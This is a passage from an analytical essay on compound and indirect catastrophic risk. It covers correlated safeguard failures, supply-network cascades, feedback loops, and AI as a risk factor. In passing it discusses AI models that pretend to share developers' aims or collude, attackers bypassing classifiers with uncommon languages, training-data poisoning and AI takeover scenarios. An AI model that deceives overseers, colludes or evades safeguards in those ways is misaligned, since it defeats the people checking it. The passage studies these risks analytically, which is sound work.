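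There is no good public evidence on how often deadlines weaken several safeguards at once at AI developers. The Financial Times report about OpenAI's shorter tests, for example, concerned only one of the three safeguards. A common cause can also improve several safeguards at once. A public failure might persuade a company to spend more on testing, security and monitoring.

A common cause of failure raises the chance of harm only when the safeguards back each other up, and not all of them do. Monitoring customer accounts, for example, can't make up for a theft of the model's weights. If any one failure is enough to cause harm, three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a 27% chance of harm. That chance drops to about 25% if a tenth of the failures have a common cause, and to 10% if the safeguards always fail together, because each safeguard fails as often as before but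 more of the failures coincide. So an analyst needs to know how an attack would unfold before deciding whether a common cause makes harm more likely.

### How different the safeguards need to be

The usual remedy for common causes is diversity, but equipment that looks diverse may contain similar parts. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had two kinds of feedwater pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a turbine, so a fault in either type of drive would have spared the other pump. In 1998, however, a common-cause failure affected the packing, a seal around the shaft, in both kinds.

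The NRC handbook records no further common-cause failure across different types of feedwater pump between 2006 and 2020. Using different types of pump therefore seems to work most of the time, though fifteen years may be too short a period to see such a rare event. Separating components also helps. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. For now, it tells analysts to multiply the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 when they assess components in separate units.

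By analogy, safeguards at two AI companies should share fewer causes of failure than safeguards at one, because the companies have different managers, deadlines and security teams. But developers train their models in similar ways, which may matter if one model is used to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture or were individually more accurate. As models improve, a second model may therefore catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than its own error rate would suggest.

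The questions could explain part of this correlation. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth, so two good models might both choose them without having anything else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to correct for this. Each model answers every question five times, and the study compares the agreement between two models with the agreement predicted from other models' wrong answers. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from monitoring for attacks, but their results make it hard to assume that models fail independently.

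Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the cheapest techniques had nearly the same weaknesses. In two of them, developers train a model towards answers that people or another AI model rate highly. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

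The techniques with the fewest weaknesses were expensive. They include Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces that weaker AI systems can solve. Dung and Mai count unwillingness to pay for safety as a failure condition, and think private companies are unlikely to pay for these techniques for fear of falling behind competitors.

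If they are right, competition could raise the risk without reducing the number of safeguards or making any of them less reliable. For example, a company might have three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. Two of them share a tenth of their failures because of a common cause, and the third is independent. All three then fail together 0.18% of the time. If the company replaces the independent one with a cheaper technique that shares the common cause, they fail together 1.1% of the time.

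Dung and Mai reasoned about each technique without measuring any failures, and they describe their analysis as exploratory. Some entries in their summary table are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and from collusion between AI systems, but concede in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Their broad finding that cheap techniques have similar weaknesses is more convincing, because those techniques all rely on much the same training process.

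### Two firms in Ecuador

Joint failures can be far worse than separate ones even without a common cause. In *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) simulated business failures across Ecuador's economy. They used value-added tax records from 2015 to map about 3.4 million buyer-supplier links among 86,385 firms.

In each simulation, one or more firms stop producing. Their customers run short of inputs and their suppliers lose sales, so both cut production, and the losses spread until they level off. Fialkowski and colleagues used an expert survey to decide which inputs are essential to each industry. If a firm is short of several essential inputs, the worst shortage determines its output. A baker with half the usual flour can make only half the bread, even with enough yeast. For nonessential inputs, the effects of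 the shortages are added together.

Customers can also replace a failed supplier, and the simulation represents how hard this is with an effective market share:

Effective market share = the supplier's normal sales ÷ the sales its industry can still provide

The share can't exceed 1, and the larger it is, the more the supplier's lost production affects its customers. Losing a firm with 2% of a healthy market has little effect, because its competitors can serve its customers. If those competitors have already failed, the same firm may be almost impossible to replace.

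Fialkowski and colleagues then compared failures that happen together with the same failures happening separately:

Amplification factor = output lost when the firms fail together ÷ sum of the output lost when each fails alone

A factor of 1 means that a joint failure does as much damage as the separate failures added together. The highest reported factor, 257, belongs to two firms that repair metal products. Their separate failures would reduce the network's output by a total of 0.36%, and their joint failure would reduce it by 94%.

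The larger of these firms had 94.3% of its market and the smaller had 2.4%. The smaller supplied a critical customer, one of 64 firms whose failure alone would stop more than 80% of the country's production in the simulation. When only the small supplier fails, its large competitor can replace it. When only the large one fails, a few of its customers stop production, but the damage stops there. When both fail, the remaining repair firms have 3.3% of the original market, and the small firm's effective share rises to 74%. The critical customer then fails, which stops most of the network's production.

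### How rare the dangerous pairs are

Such pairs are extremely rare. In a random sample of two million pairs, 0.14% had an amplification factor above 4, and most of the amplified pairs did very little total damage. No sampled pair that reduced output by at least 1% had a factor above 2. Over all pairs, interaction increased the average damage from two simultaneous failures by 0.71%, so adding the separate losses is a very good approximation for two firms chosen at random.

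To find the most damaging pairs, Fialkowski and colleagues simulated random groups of 100 or 500 firms failing together. They kept any group that did at least three times the damage expected from adding up the separate failures, then removed each firm in turn to see which ones were responsible. After excluding 95 firms that were dangerous by themselves, they found 28 pairs whose joint failure would reduce output by more than 90%.

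There are more than 3.6 billion possible pairs, so a randomly chosen pair has about a 1 in 130 million chance of being one of these 28. These odds are reassuring only if failures are random. An attacker with the tax records could run the same search and pick a pair. Wars and natural disasters also tend to hit related firms together, since companies in the same industry are often located near each other.

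Some joint failures do less damage than the sum of the separate failures. If two failures each halve a different essential input of the same customer, that customer still loses only half its production. Fialkowski and colleagues compared pairs of cargo-handling firms in the part of the network around Ecuador's seafood industry. If the largest and fifth-largest firms failed separately, the losses would add up to 6.7% of that network's output, but if they failed together, it would lose 35%. For the two largest firms, the separate losses would add up to 7.2%, and the joint loss would be 6.7%. An analyst therefore can't find the dangerous combinations just by looking for the biggest firms.

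Checking each industry for spare suppliers is also not enough. Of the 32 most destructive pairs of company failures examined, 17 caused their damage through another industry that both failures disrupted. For instance, the failure of either a steam generator maker or a drinks company with 60% of its market caused little damage beyond that company's own surroundings, but the two failures together left the drinks industry with too few working suppliers.

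The 94% figure is not a forecast, because the simulation leaves out price changes, inventories, imports and the search for new suppliers. Fialkowski and colleagues say the results are an upper bound if the cascades unfold slowly. It's also hard to believe that any one of 64 firms could stop four fifths of a real economy. But these omissions affect the size of the amplification more than its mechanism. As long as efforts to replace lost supplies can fail under enough strain, two failures together can overwhelm them even if one alone would not.

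The result also depends on including replacement in the model. Fialkowski and colleagues ran a standard model of bank losses on a network of 19 banks. Joint failures never did more damage than the sum of what each failure did alone, because banks in that model cannot replace lost funding and no bank can lose more than all of its capital. Losing backups can amplify damage only if the system has backups that can fail, so a safety measure that copes well with single failures can make a system look safer than it is when several happen together.

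### What a loop does to a small push

Feedback can turn a small change into a large one without any second failure. Suppose that a push of size 1 goes round a loop and returns as a further push of size g. That push returns as g², then g³, and so on. If g is between −1 and 1, the total effect settles at

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If g, the fraction of each push that a feedback loop returns, is 0.5, the total effect is twice the original push, because 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If g is negative, the loop opposes the original push. At g = −0.5, the total effect is two thirds of the original push.

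| Fraction returned (g) | Total effect of a push of 1 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

To calculate g for a race, we multiply the responses at each step of the loop. Suppose one developer cuts its testing by 10 days, a rival responds with a cut half as large, 5 days, and the first developer then cuts half of that again, 2.5 days. Here g is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If they keep responding this way, the first developer eventually cuts a total of 13.3 days and the rival cuts 6.7. If each matched 90% of the other's cuts, g would be 0.81 and the first developer would cut about 53 days, assuming it had that many days of testing to cut.

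When g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing. At g = 1, each push returns in full, so after ten trips round the loop the total is 11 times the original push, and it grows by the same amount on every trip. At g = 1.2, each return is larger than the last, and after ten trips the total is about 32 times the original push. The formula gives −5 here, which is meaningless because the sum has no limit. A loop with g below −1 can also be unstable if the response comes late, because each correction overshoots by more than the last.

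No real process grows forever, so g changes as the loop runs. A company can't cut more testing than it was doing, and customers, governments or employees may eventually object. A loop could start with g above 1, do a great deal of harm, and slow down only when little is left to damage. An analyst who measured g only at the end would wrongly conclude that the process had been stable.

How long each trip around the loop takes also matters. With g at 0.9, the total eventually reaches 10, but if each trip takes a year, the total is only 3.4 after three years. People have time to weaken a slow loop, but a loop between automated systems might finish before anyone notices.

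When several loops act on the same thing and take equally long, we can add their values of g to a first approximation. The pauses after the July 2026 incidents may have been restraining feedback, in which visible harm made developers slow down. If such restraint has a g of −0.3, it would reduce a push of 1 to 0.77 when no other loop is acting. Alongside a reinforcing loop of 0.8, it would reduce the total from 5 to 2. A modest restraint therefore helps most when the reinforcing loop is strong, but it may come too late if people respond only to harm they can see.

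Feedback can also make a common cause worse. In the deadline example, suppose mild pressure alone would raise each safeguard's failure rate from 5% to 10%, but a feedback loop doubles this rise, taking the rate to 15%. The chance that all three safeguards fail would go from 0.0125% to 0.1% without the loop and to 0.34% with it, so the loop more than triples the chance of a joint failure.

### From pumps and firms to AI

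The same arithmetic applies to AI, but the NRC's numbers can't be reused for it. The NRC can estimate common-cause failures because plants have reported them for decades and a pump does roughly the same job from year to year. AI developers replace their models every few months, and some of the safeguards change too. There is no reason to think that a tenth of AI safeguard failures share a cause, and the share could be much lower or higher.

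AI safeguards also differ from a pump because attackers may try to defeat them. An attacker can keep trying until the safeguards happen to be weak, or look for a single method that gets past all of them. If a model's training and a separate classifier both fail to stop harmful requests in an uncommon language, for example, the attacker needs to discover this only once. Failure rates from ordinary use would then understate the danger.

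To repeat the Ecuador study for AI, researchers would need to know which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on which models, and how quickly each could switch. Two AI providers might each name the other's model as the emergency replacement for their own, but if one provider fails, the other may not have enough computing capacity for both sets of customers. An organization's backup might also run on the same underlying model as its main system, so a fault in that model could disable both.

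*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* illustrates this kind of feedback with an imagined electricity network in which AI trading agents follow each other and make prices volatile. The scenario is based on existing research, but no real network was measured for it, and research on such risks is only beginning, according to the paper. The scenario shows how a loop could arise but gives no value for g, so we can't tell whether the loop would fade away or grow.

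Fialkowski and colleagues measured lost production, and even a large loss is not necessarily a catastrophe in the sense of mass death. A two-day halt in most of a country's factories would be expensive, but a two-month halt in food, water and medicine could kill many people. Their simulation has no time scale, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

The logic of substitutes applies more directly, including to the attackers safeguards are meant to stop. If attackers can switch between two equally capable models, restricting only one prevents almost no misuse, but restricting both could prevent most of it. Each developer might correctly calculate that its own restrictions make little difference, and both might then drop them, even though the restrictions would have made a large difference together.

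## How earlier harm weakens later prevention and recovery

Two harms can combine even if they happen years apart. A war or a long decline in public trust may end without a catastrophe but leave a society with less money, weaker institutions or less willingness to cooperate when the next danger arrives. How much this matters depends on how long the weakness lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any year and becomes a catastrophe 10% of the time in a healthy society but 30% of the time in one weakened by war. If the society recovers from the war in 5 years, the war adds about 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If recovery takes 30 years, it adds about 5 points.

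### Vulnerability and latent risk

One framework for global catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of losing a tenth or more of humanity, combines hazards and vulnerability with amplification and latent risk. Amplification occurs when a hazard that has struck does much more damage than its direct impact. A latent risk is dormant now and becomes active only under certain future conditions.

This meaning of amplification is narrower than UNDRR's, which also covers changes in a hazard's likelihood. In the narrower sense, a race that makes a leak more likely helps create a hazard, and amplification can begin only after something has gone wrong. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost world trade billions of dollars. People's responses can also amplify a hazard. When food prices jump, some countries restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which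 usually pushes prices up further.

Three trends have probably made the world more vulnerable to very large shocks: countries depend more on each other, they rely on fewer crops and suppliers, and most people now need advanced technology to stay alive. These trends also protect people from smaller shocks. If ten regions each have an independent 10% chance of losing their harvest in a given year and do not trade, at least one goes hungry in 65% of years, but all ten almost never do. If they trade through a shared grain pool that can cover three failed harvests but collapses if there are four, everyone eats in 98.7% of years and everyone goes hungry in the other 1.3%. Trade therefore reduces the average number of hungry regions from 1 a year to 0.13, but makes it much more likely that all ten go hungry at once.

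Latent risks, which cause harm only if something else goes wrong, are easier to overlook. Governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would create a risk of very rapid warming if a war stopped the spraying. Using up the most accessible coal and oil may create a similar risk, because survivors of a global collapse might need them to industrialize again. Suppose that the chance of such a collapse is 5% this century, and that the lack of easy fuel lowers the chance of rebuilding from 95% to 80%. The lack of fuel then adds 0.75 percentage points to the chance of permanent loss, which an assessment of present conditions alone would miss.

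### Great-power war

Great-power war is the clearest case outside AI of a risk that acts mainly by increasing other risks. Ord attributes at least one percentage point of existential risk to it, but little of that comes from the fighting itself. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or 3% of humanity, so a war would have to kill more than 30 times that share to cause extinction.

Nuclear weapons could make a war far deadlier, but Ord said in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, that there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to human extinction. In his book he put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. He attributed a tenth of total existential risk to war, or about 1.7 percentage points, so more than nine tenths of war's contribution must come by routes other than nuclear war. He estimated the risks from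 unaligned AI and pandemics at 1 in 10 and 1 in 30. If the rest of war's contribution came only through those two, removing the prospect of war would have to reduce both by about 12%. That seems plausible, but it is only a consistency check, because Ord did not reach his figure for war by adding up separate paths.

War, or the fear of it, can lead governments to develop more dangerous weapons. Governments built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union later developed intercontinental missiles and missile submarines because they feared a war, although they never fought each other directly. Similar fears could now speed up work on biological weapons or military AI and leave less time to test them. They might also lead governments to develop better defences, such as faster ways to detect a pathogen. There is good historical evidence that rivalry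 produces dangerous weapons, but much less on whether the next ones will threaten humanity's survival.

Rivalry also weakens cooperation. New START, the main remaining nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026. To replace it, the two countries would have had to reach an agreement while on opposite sides of a proxy war in Ukraine. Warhead stockpiles had been falling since 1986, and Ord thought in 2024 that they would most likely begin to rise. If he was right, the damage to cooperation would make a later war both more likely and more dangerous.

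The conflict caused only part of this decline. The MacArthur Foundation had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and its withdrawal forced experts to leave the field. Ord does not attribute the withdrawal to international tension.

War could also leave the survivors less able to cope with a pandemic or a famine, though the historical evidence for this is weaker. The two world wars barely show on a graph of world population, and many of the countries involved recovered quickly. War can also lead to new institutions for cooperation, as when the victors of the Second World War founded the United Nations. A future war could be much worse, but slow recovery would become the main danger only if the war did enormous damage without killing everyone.

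### Climate change, food and conflict

For climate change, the most discussed path involves food, displacement and conflict. Heat, drought and pests reduce harvests, and extreme weather damages the roads, ports and stores that supply food. Some people who lose their livelihoods move elsewhere. Scarcity and displacement may raise the chance of violence, especially where governments are already weak. Violence makes it harder to protect forests, soils and wildlife, and damage to these can reduce harvests further. If each of these effects were strong enough, food systems and governments could keep damaging each other until neither recovered.

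The link from warming to harvests has the best evidence. In 2019 the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, judged with medium confidence that the risk of unstable food supplies would be very high at around 2°C of warming. An earlier IPCC report highlighted projections that maize yields in Africa could fall by 19% and bean yields by 68% under much greater warming. However, few studies had looked at warming of 4°C or more. Average yields have risen a great deal since 1980 despite warming, and better crops and irrigation could offset further losses. Famine in a poor region is therefore much more likely than a collapse of the world's food supply.

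Damage to nature may also affect food less than people expect. Wiblin and colleagues cite an estimate that losing all pollinators, including honeybees, would reduce global crop production by only 3 to 8%. That would still be a serious loss, particularly for nutrition. Soil loss and drought could do more damage, so the estimate weakens the case for only one part of the loop.

The evidence linking climate to conflict is mixed. A 2017 review by Adrien Detges found that extreme weather seemed to affect violence more than long-term climate trends, and that the effects seemed stronger on small-scale violence than on international war. It is also hard to tell how much displacement contributes to conflict, because war itself forces people to move. Participants in international wargames have linked climate change to more conflict through displacement, failing states and shortages of food and water.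 These games show what informed people find plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Warming reduces harvests in vulnerable regions | Strong for moderate warming, thin for 4°C or more |
| Harvest losses and extreme weather displace people | Good for some places, hard to separate from other causes |
| Scarcity and displacement increase local violence | Mixed, with large differences between places |
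| Local violence leads to war between great powers | Little direct evidence |
| The damage becomes permanent | Speculative |

The link between climate change and nuclear war is especially uncertain. Researchers have identified about 60 incidents that might have led to a nuclear exchange but did not. Climate change could contribute to nuclear war by weakening whatever kept those incidents from escalating, for example by making two governments more likely to believe a false alarm. But as of 2021, nobody had rigorously assessed how climate change affects the risk of nuclear war.

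The most extreme warming now looks less likely. Ord notes that emissions are well below the worst of the standard scenarios, on which many of the direst predictions depend. The IPCC has also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Lower emissions reduce the risk itself, whereas the new range means the worst outcomes were always less likely than scientists had feared. Neither change is evidence about how strongly hunger leads to war, but both lower the estimated chance of the harvest losses that would start the chain.

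### AI systems as risk factors

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) look for similar paths to existential catastrophe, considering only AI systems that already exist or have a clear route to being built. They argue that these systems can contribute to existential risk by changing who has power and how people get information. The next table lists some of the paths they propose and the main doubt about each.

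| Effect of AI | Later risk | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| States compete for an advantage in AI | Nuclear war, biological weapons, carelessly built advanced AI | The same states might be rivals anyway |
| Recommendation systems spread false or divisive content | Weak responses to pandemics and climate change | People were divided before these systems existed |
| Attackers use AI to break into computer systems | Greater tension between nuclear states | Defenders use AI too |
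| Governments use AI for surveillance | A permanent repressive regime | Most repressive regimes eventually change or fall |
| Developers use energy to train and run AI | Climate change | The size of the effect compared with other emissions |

The information path fits the idea of weakened prevention best. Advertising pays for much of the internet, so companies design recommendation systems to keep people's attention, and emotional or divisive material often holds it well. In a pandemic, people must trust officials enough to wear masks, isolate or accept a vaccine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the false claims spread on social media during Covid could make a deadlier pandemic harder to contain. There is good evidence that such claims circulated widely. To estimate AI's contribution, we would also need to know how many people would have refused a vaccine without the algorithms.

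AI may also make governments less able to regulate the companies that build it. In February 2021, the Australian government proposed making platforms such as Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement. The case shows that large technology companies can pressure a government, but the government was not powerless, and the dispute was not about preventing a catastrophe.

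AI could strengthen or weaken cybersecurity. It can search large amounts of network data for signs of an intrusion, but attackers can also corrupt AI systems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a case in which faulty data making up 8% of the training data could change a medical system's recommended drug doses by more than 75% for half of patients. If a military warning system had a similar weakness, false information could contribute to a nuclear crisis. The attacker would also need access to the training data, and commanders would have to trust the result.

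A well-documented effect can be tiny. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report an estimate that training one language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. That is about one hundred-millionth of the world's yearly emissions. AI's effect on the climate depends on the total emissions from all AI use and on anything AI does to reduce emissions elsewhere.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they do not try to assess AI's net effect on existential risk. The paths they describe are therefore reasons to investigate AI as a risk factor, but don't provide a value for Ord's subtraction. One path leads to artificial general intelligence and so depends on assumptions about more advanced AI, but the others could exist even if nobody ever built such a system.

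### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, a single abrupt event causes it, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than humans. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

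Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI causes many harms, such as manipulation, security breaches and lost jobs, that are serious but not existential by themselves.
2. Economic, political and military systems depend on each other, so damage to one can worsen damage to another.
3. As the damage accumulates, these systems become less able to correct themselves.
4. Once they are weak enough, a modest shock can cause failures to spread between them.
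5. In a closely connected world, the resulting collapse could be global and irreversible.

If all five claims are true, AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any single AI system being extremely powerful. There is good evidence that AI causes some of these harms and that modern systems depend on each other. It is much harder to show that the damage accumulates faster than people repair it, or that a collapse would be permanent.

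Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with an imagined world in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, and mass surveillance has discouraged dissent. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Criminals can attack essential services through poorly secured household devices.

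Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI faults that had seemed minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

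The scenario shows how one harm could make another worse, but its trigger is itself severe. An attack that cut off power across three continents could kill a very large number of people even in a healthy society. Kasirzadeh does not consider what the same attack would do to a society without the manipulation, surveillance and unemployment. If that society would also collapse, the attack is the main cause of the catastrophe.

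### Whether repair keeps up with damage

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a graph in which damage sometimes falls as society recovers but rises overall. Whether damage keeps rising depends on how fast people repair it. Suppose AI adds 2 points of damage to a society each year, people repair 10% of the accumulated damage each year, and the society collapses at 30 points. Damage levels off at 20 points, where people repair the same 2 points a year that AI adds, so small harms can continue forever without causing a collapse.

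Earlier damage still makes the society more vulnerable. A sudden shock of 15 points would do no lasting harm to an undamaged society, but it would push one already at 20 points to 35, past the collapse point of 30. If people repaired only 5% of the damage each year, damage would level off at 40 points instead of 20, and the society would reach the collapse point after about 27 years even without a shock.

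The hypothesis is most convincing where AI makes harm harder to repair. Courts, journalists, elections and public debate help people notice and correct mistakes. If AI made these work less well, small harms could become more dangerous even if they didn't become more frequent. AI could also speed up repair by helping people detect fraud, fix software or develop medicines. Either effect could be larger, and the balance could differ between countries.

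Kasirzadeh compares AI's harms with greenhouse gases and with the steady build-up of nuclear weapons. The comparison with greenhouse gases fits because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so each year's emissions add to what is already there. The nuclear build-up also illustrates how accumulation can reverse, since the number of warheads fell for decades after 1986, partly because governments negotiated limits.

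The evidence from Covid is mixed. Ord observes that people united against the disease at first but divided along existing political lines as the crisis went on. He was disappointed by the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control, and mentions the hypothesis that their skills had declined over decades of little use. If so, institutions can also become worse at prevention during quiet periods, and an occasional small crisis might help them maintain their skills. But the pandemic did not produce the response Ord expected, as spending on defences against future pandemics remained weak in the United Kingdom and was even worse in the United States.

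Although the pandemic may have left the world no better at acting together, it did advance science. Experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one, and the world is now better at making them. Researchers also learned that they had underestimated how easily diseases spread through the air, which strengthened the case for better ventilation and filters.

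Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that these interactions are too complex to predict. She replies that the complexity makes her account more realistic, and that researchers could monitor warning signs and test the hypothesis with simulations. This is a reasonable research plan, but the hypothesis is not yet testable because she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds. Without them, someone could respond to any amount of damage by saying that the collapse is still to come.

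### From collapse to permanent loss

One objection is that past societies have often collapsed without humanity losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that Covid showed how a local crisis can quickly become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than in the past, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. Most economies recovered from the severe global disruption that Covid caused.

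A society can suffer permanent loss even when people survive. European diseases may have killed as much as 90% of the local population in the Americas, according to Wiblin and colleagues. They also left many of the survivors less able to resist conquest, and many of those societies never regained their independence. Yet humanity as a whole was not close to extinction, and the rest of the world continued to develop. After a global collapse, survivors would have no intact region to provide tools, food or knowledge, but they would also face no invasion from one.

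Past recoveries may also make us too confident that we would recover again. The historical record contains only shocks that people survived, because nobody would be left to study one that killed everyone. Earlier societies also fell back on farming methods that many people still knew, whereas most people today could not feed themselves without fuel, fertilizer and machinery. Survivors might also have to rebuild in a less stable climate, but they would have books, metals and tools that earlier societies did not have.

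Even a disaster that killed almost everyone would not necessarily lead to extinction. Luisa Rodriguez examined this question in 2020. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people might leave 800,000 survivors in 80 separate groups. If each group independently had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02%. But the groups might not be independent. If there were also a 1% chance that the same cold weather, disease or crop failure killed every group, the risk of extinction would be about 1%, nearly fifty times higher.

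## Methods for tracing and estimating an indirect chain

The earlier example of a race, a security cut, a leak and a misuse catastrophe used invented probabilities. Analysts can study a real chain with several established methods. An event tree or a Bayesian network combines estimates for each step into a probability for the whole chain. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which needs no probabilities, to look for points where people could lose control of a process. A causal loop diagram shows how an effect can feed back into its own cause.

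### Event trees and fault trees

To draw an event tree, an analyst starts with one event and splits the future at each later step, usually according to whether the next event happens. Each branch has a probability given everything that happened before it, and multiplying along a path gives the chance of that path. The invented race has four paths that end in catastrophe:

| Security cut | Leak | Chance of this path | Share of the risk |
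|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.768% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 0.082% | 9% |
| No | Yes | 0.032% | 3% |
| No | No | 0.078% | 8% |

The paths add up to a risk of 0.96%. About a sixth of that comes from paths without a leak, which aren't part of the story of the race. This tree covers only a world with a race, so to find what the race adds, the analyst has to draw a second tree for a world without one and subtract its total. The second tree gives 0.39%, so the race adds 0.57 percentage points.

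In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the catastrophe and works backwards. If the catastrophe is an attack using an AI model, the attacker needs a capable model and the ability to use it. The attacker could steal the model, open an account with its developer, or download one with open weights. Working backwards makes it easier to notice routes to the harm that don't involve a race.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, combine both directions. They adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors choose a feature of an AI system, such as a capability or its access to tools, and trace the steps from it to a harm. They then start from serious harms and work back to the features that could contribute. A simple scenario has three factors:

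P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given". Assessors estimate each factor separately, using its own evidence. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors would consider how closely the test resembled real use, then record the result as partial evidence of how often real users could get past the filter.

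Assessors using this method choose from nine likelihood bands, from more than 1 in 10 to less than one in a trillion, so they don't have to give exact probabilities. Broad bands avoid false precision, but they can hide how much one risk adds to another. If a band runs from 0.1% to 1%, for example, then 0.39% and 0.96% both fall inside it, and the race would seem to add nothing even though it more than doubles the risk.

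The method's summary can also hide a contribution. When assessors write several scenarios for the same group of features, the summary includes only the highest risk level among them. This keeps the worst scenario visible, but a race that acted through ten moderate paths would look no more dangerous than one that acted through a single path. Because a race is not a feature of any single AI system, assessors would also have to assess the same system twice, under different assumptions about competition, to estimate the race's effect.

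Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates have limits. People are bad at distinguishing between very low probabilities, estimates for events that have never happened are hard to check, and two teams may reach different results. The method came with a spreadsheet tool that was still in early user testing.

The quality of the inputs also varies along the chain. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that analysts of cyber misuse have a standard catalogue of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, and decades of records about real attackers. A catastrophic loss of control over AI has no agreed list of steps and no past case. The race chain falls between the two. Analysts could use the cyber records to estimate its last link, but they have no comparable record of how competition changes a developer's security.

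### Setting a race and observing one

An event tree becomes unwieldy when one condition affects several steps. In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws each variable once, with arrows from causes to effects, and gives each variable a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest such networks for groups of related pathways. They also say that writing down the starting probabilities gives people who disagree something definite to discuss. But the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

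We can use the network to estimate how likely a catastrophe is if we observe a race, or how likely it would be if someone started a race and changed nothing else except through the race's effects. These estimates can differ because observing a race also gives us evidence about its causes. Ord's subtraction requires the second kind of estimate, which concerns starting or removing a race.

Rapid growth in AI capabilities is a likely common cause of races and misuse. It attracts investors and new competitors, which can start a race, and it gives attackers better tools whether or not anyone is racing. Races and misuse would therefore tend to rise together even if racing had no effect on misuse, a problem statisticians call confounding.

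To see how large the error can be, suppose that fast and slow capability growth are equally likely. A race occurs in 90% of worlds with fast growth and in 10% of worlds with slow growth. The chances of a misuse catastrophe, again invented, are:

| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| No race | 0.18% | 0.60% |
| Race | 0.52% | 1.40% |

An analyst who simply compares worlds with and without a race is mostly comparing fast growth with slow growth. The chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 1.40% + 0.1 × 0.52%, or 1.31%, in worlds with a race and 0.1 × 0.60% + 0.9 × 0.18%, or 0.22%, in worlds without one. The race therefore seems to add 1.09 percentage points.

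Now suppose someone could impose a race on every world. Growth would still be fast in only half of them, so the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5 × 1.40% + 0.5 × 0.52%, or 0.96%. Removing the race from every world would give 0.39%. The race therefore adds 0.57 points, as in the original example, and the simple comparison nearly doubles its effect. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a variable that someone sets:

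P(catastrophe | do(race)) = sum over growth rates of P(catastrophe | race, growth) × P(growth)

This correction works only if growth comes before the race. If racing speeds up growth, the extra growth is part of the race's contribution, and 1.09 points is the right answer. Both explanations fit the same records of races, growth and catastrophes, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The analyst would need to know which came first, or find a case where competition changed for an unrelated reason, such as two developers merging for tax purposes. Growth and racing probably encourage each other.

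A Bayesian network can't contain a cycle, so an analyst who wants to show growth and racing affecting each other has to split the variables by date. Growth in one year can then affect racing in the next, which can affect growth in the year after. Each added year needs its own estimates.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. If races occur mainly between rich companies with good security teams, those companies might leak no more often than others even though racing makes them less secure. An analyst therefore can't assume that the raw correlation is an upper limit on the effect.

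### Looking for lost control with STPA

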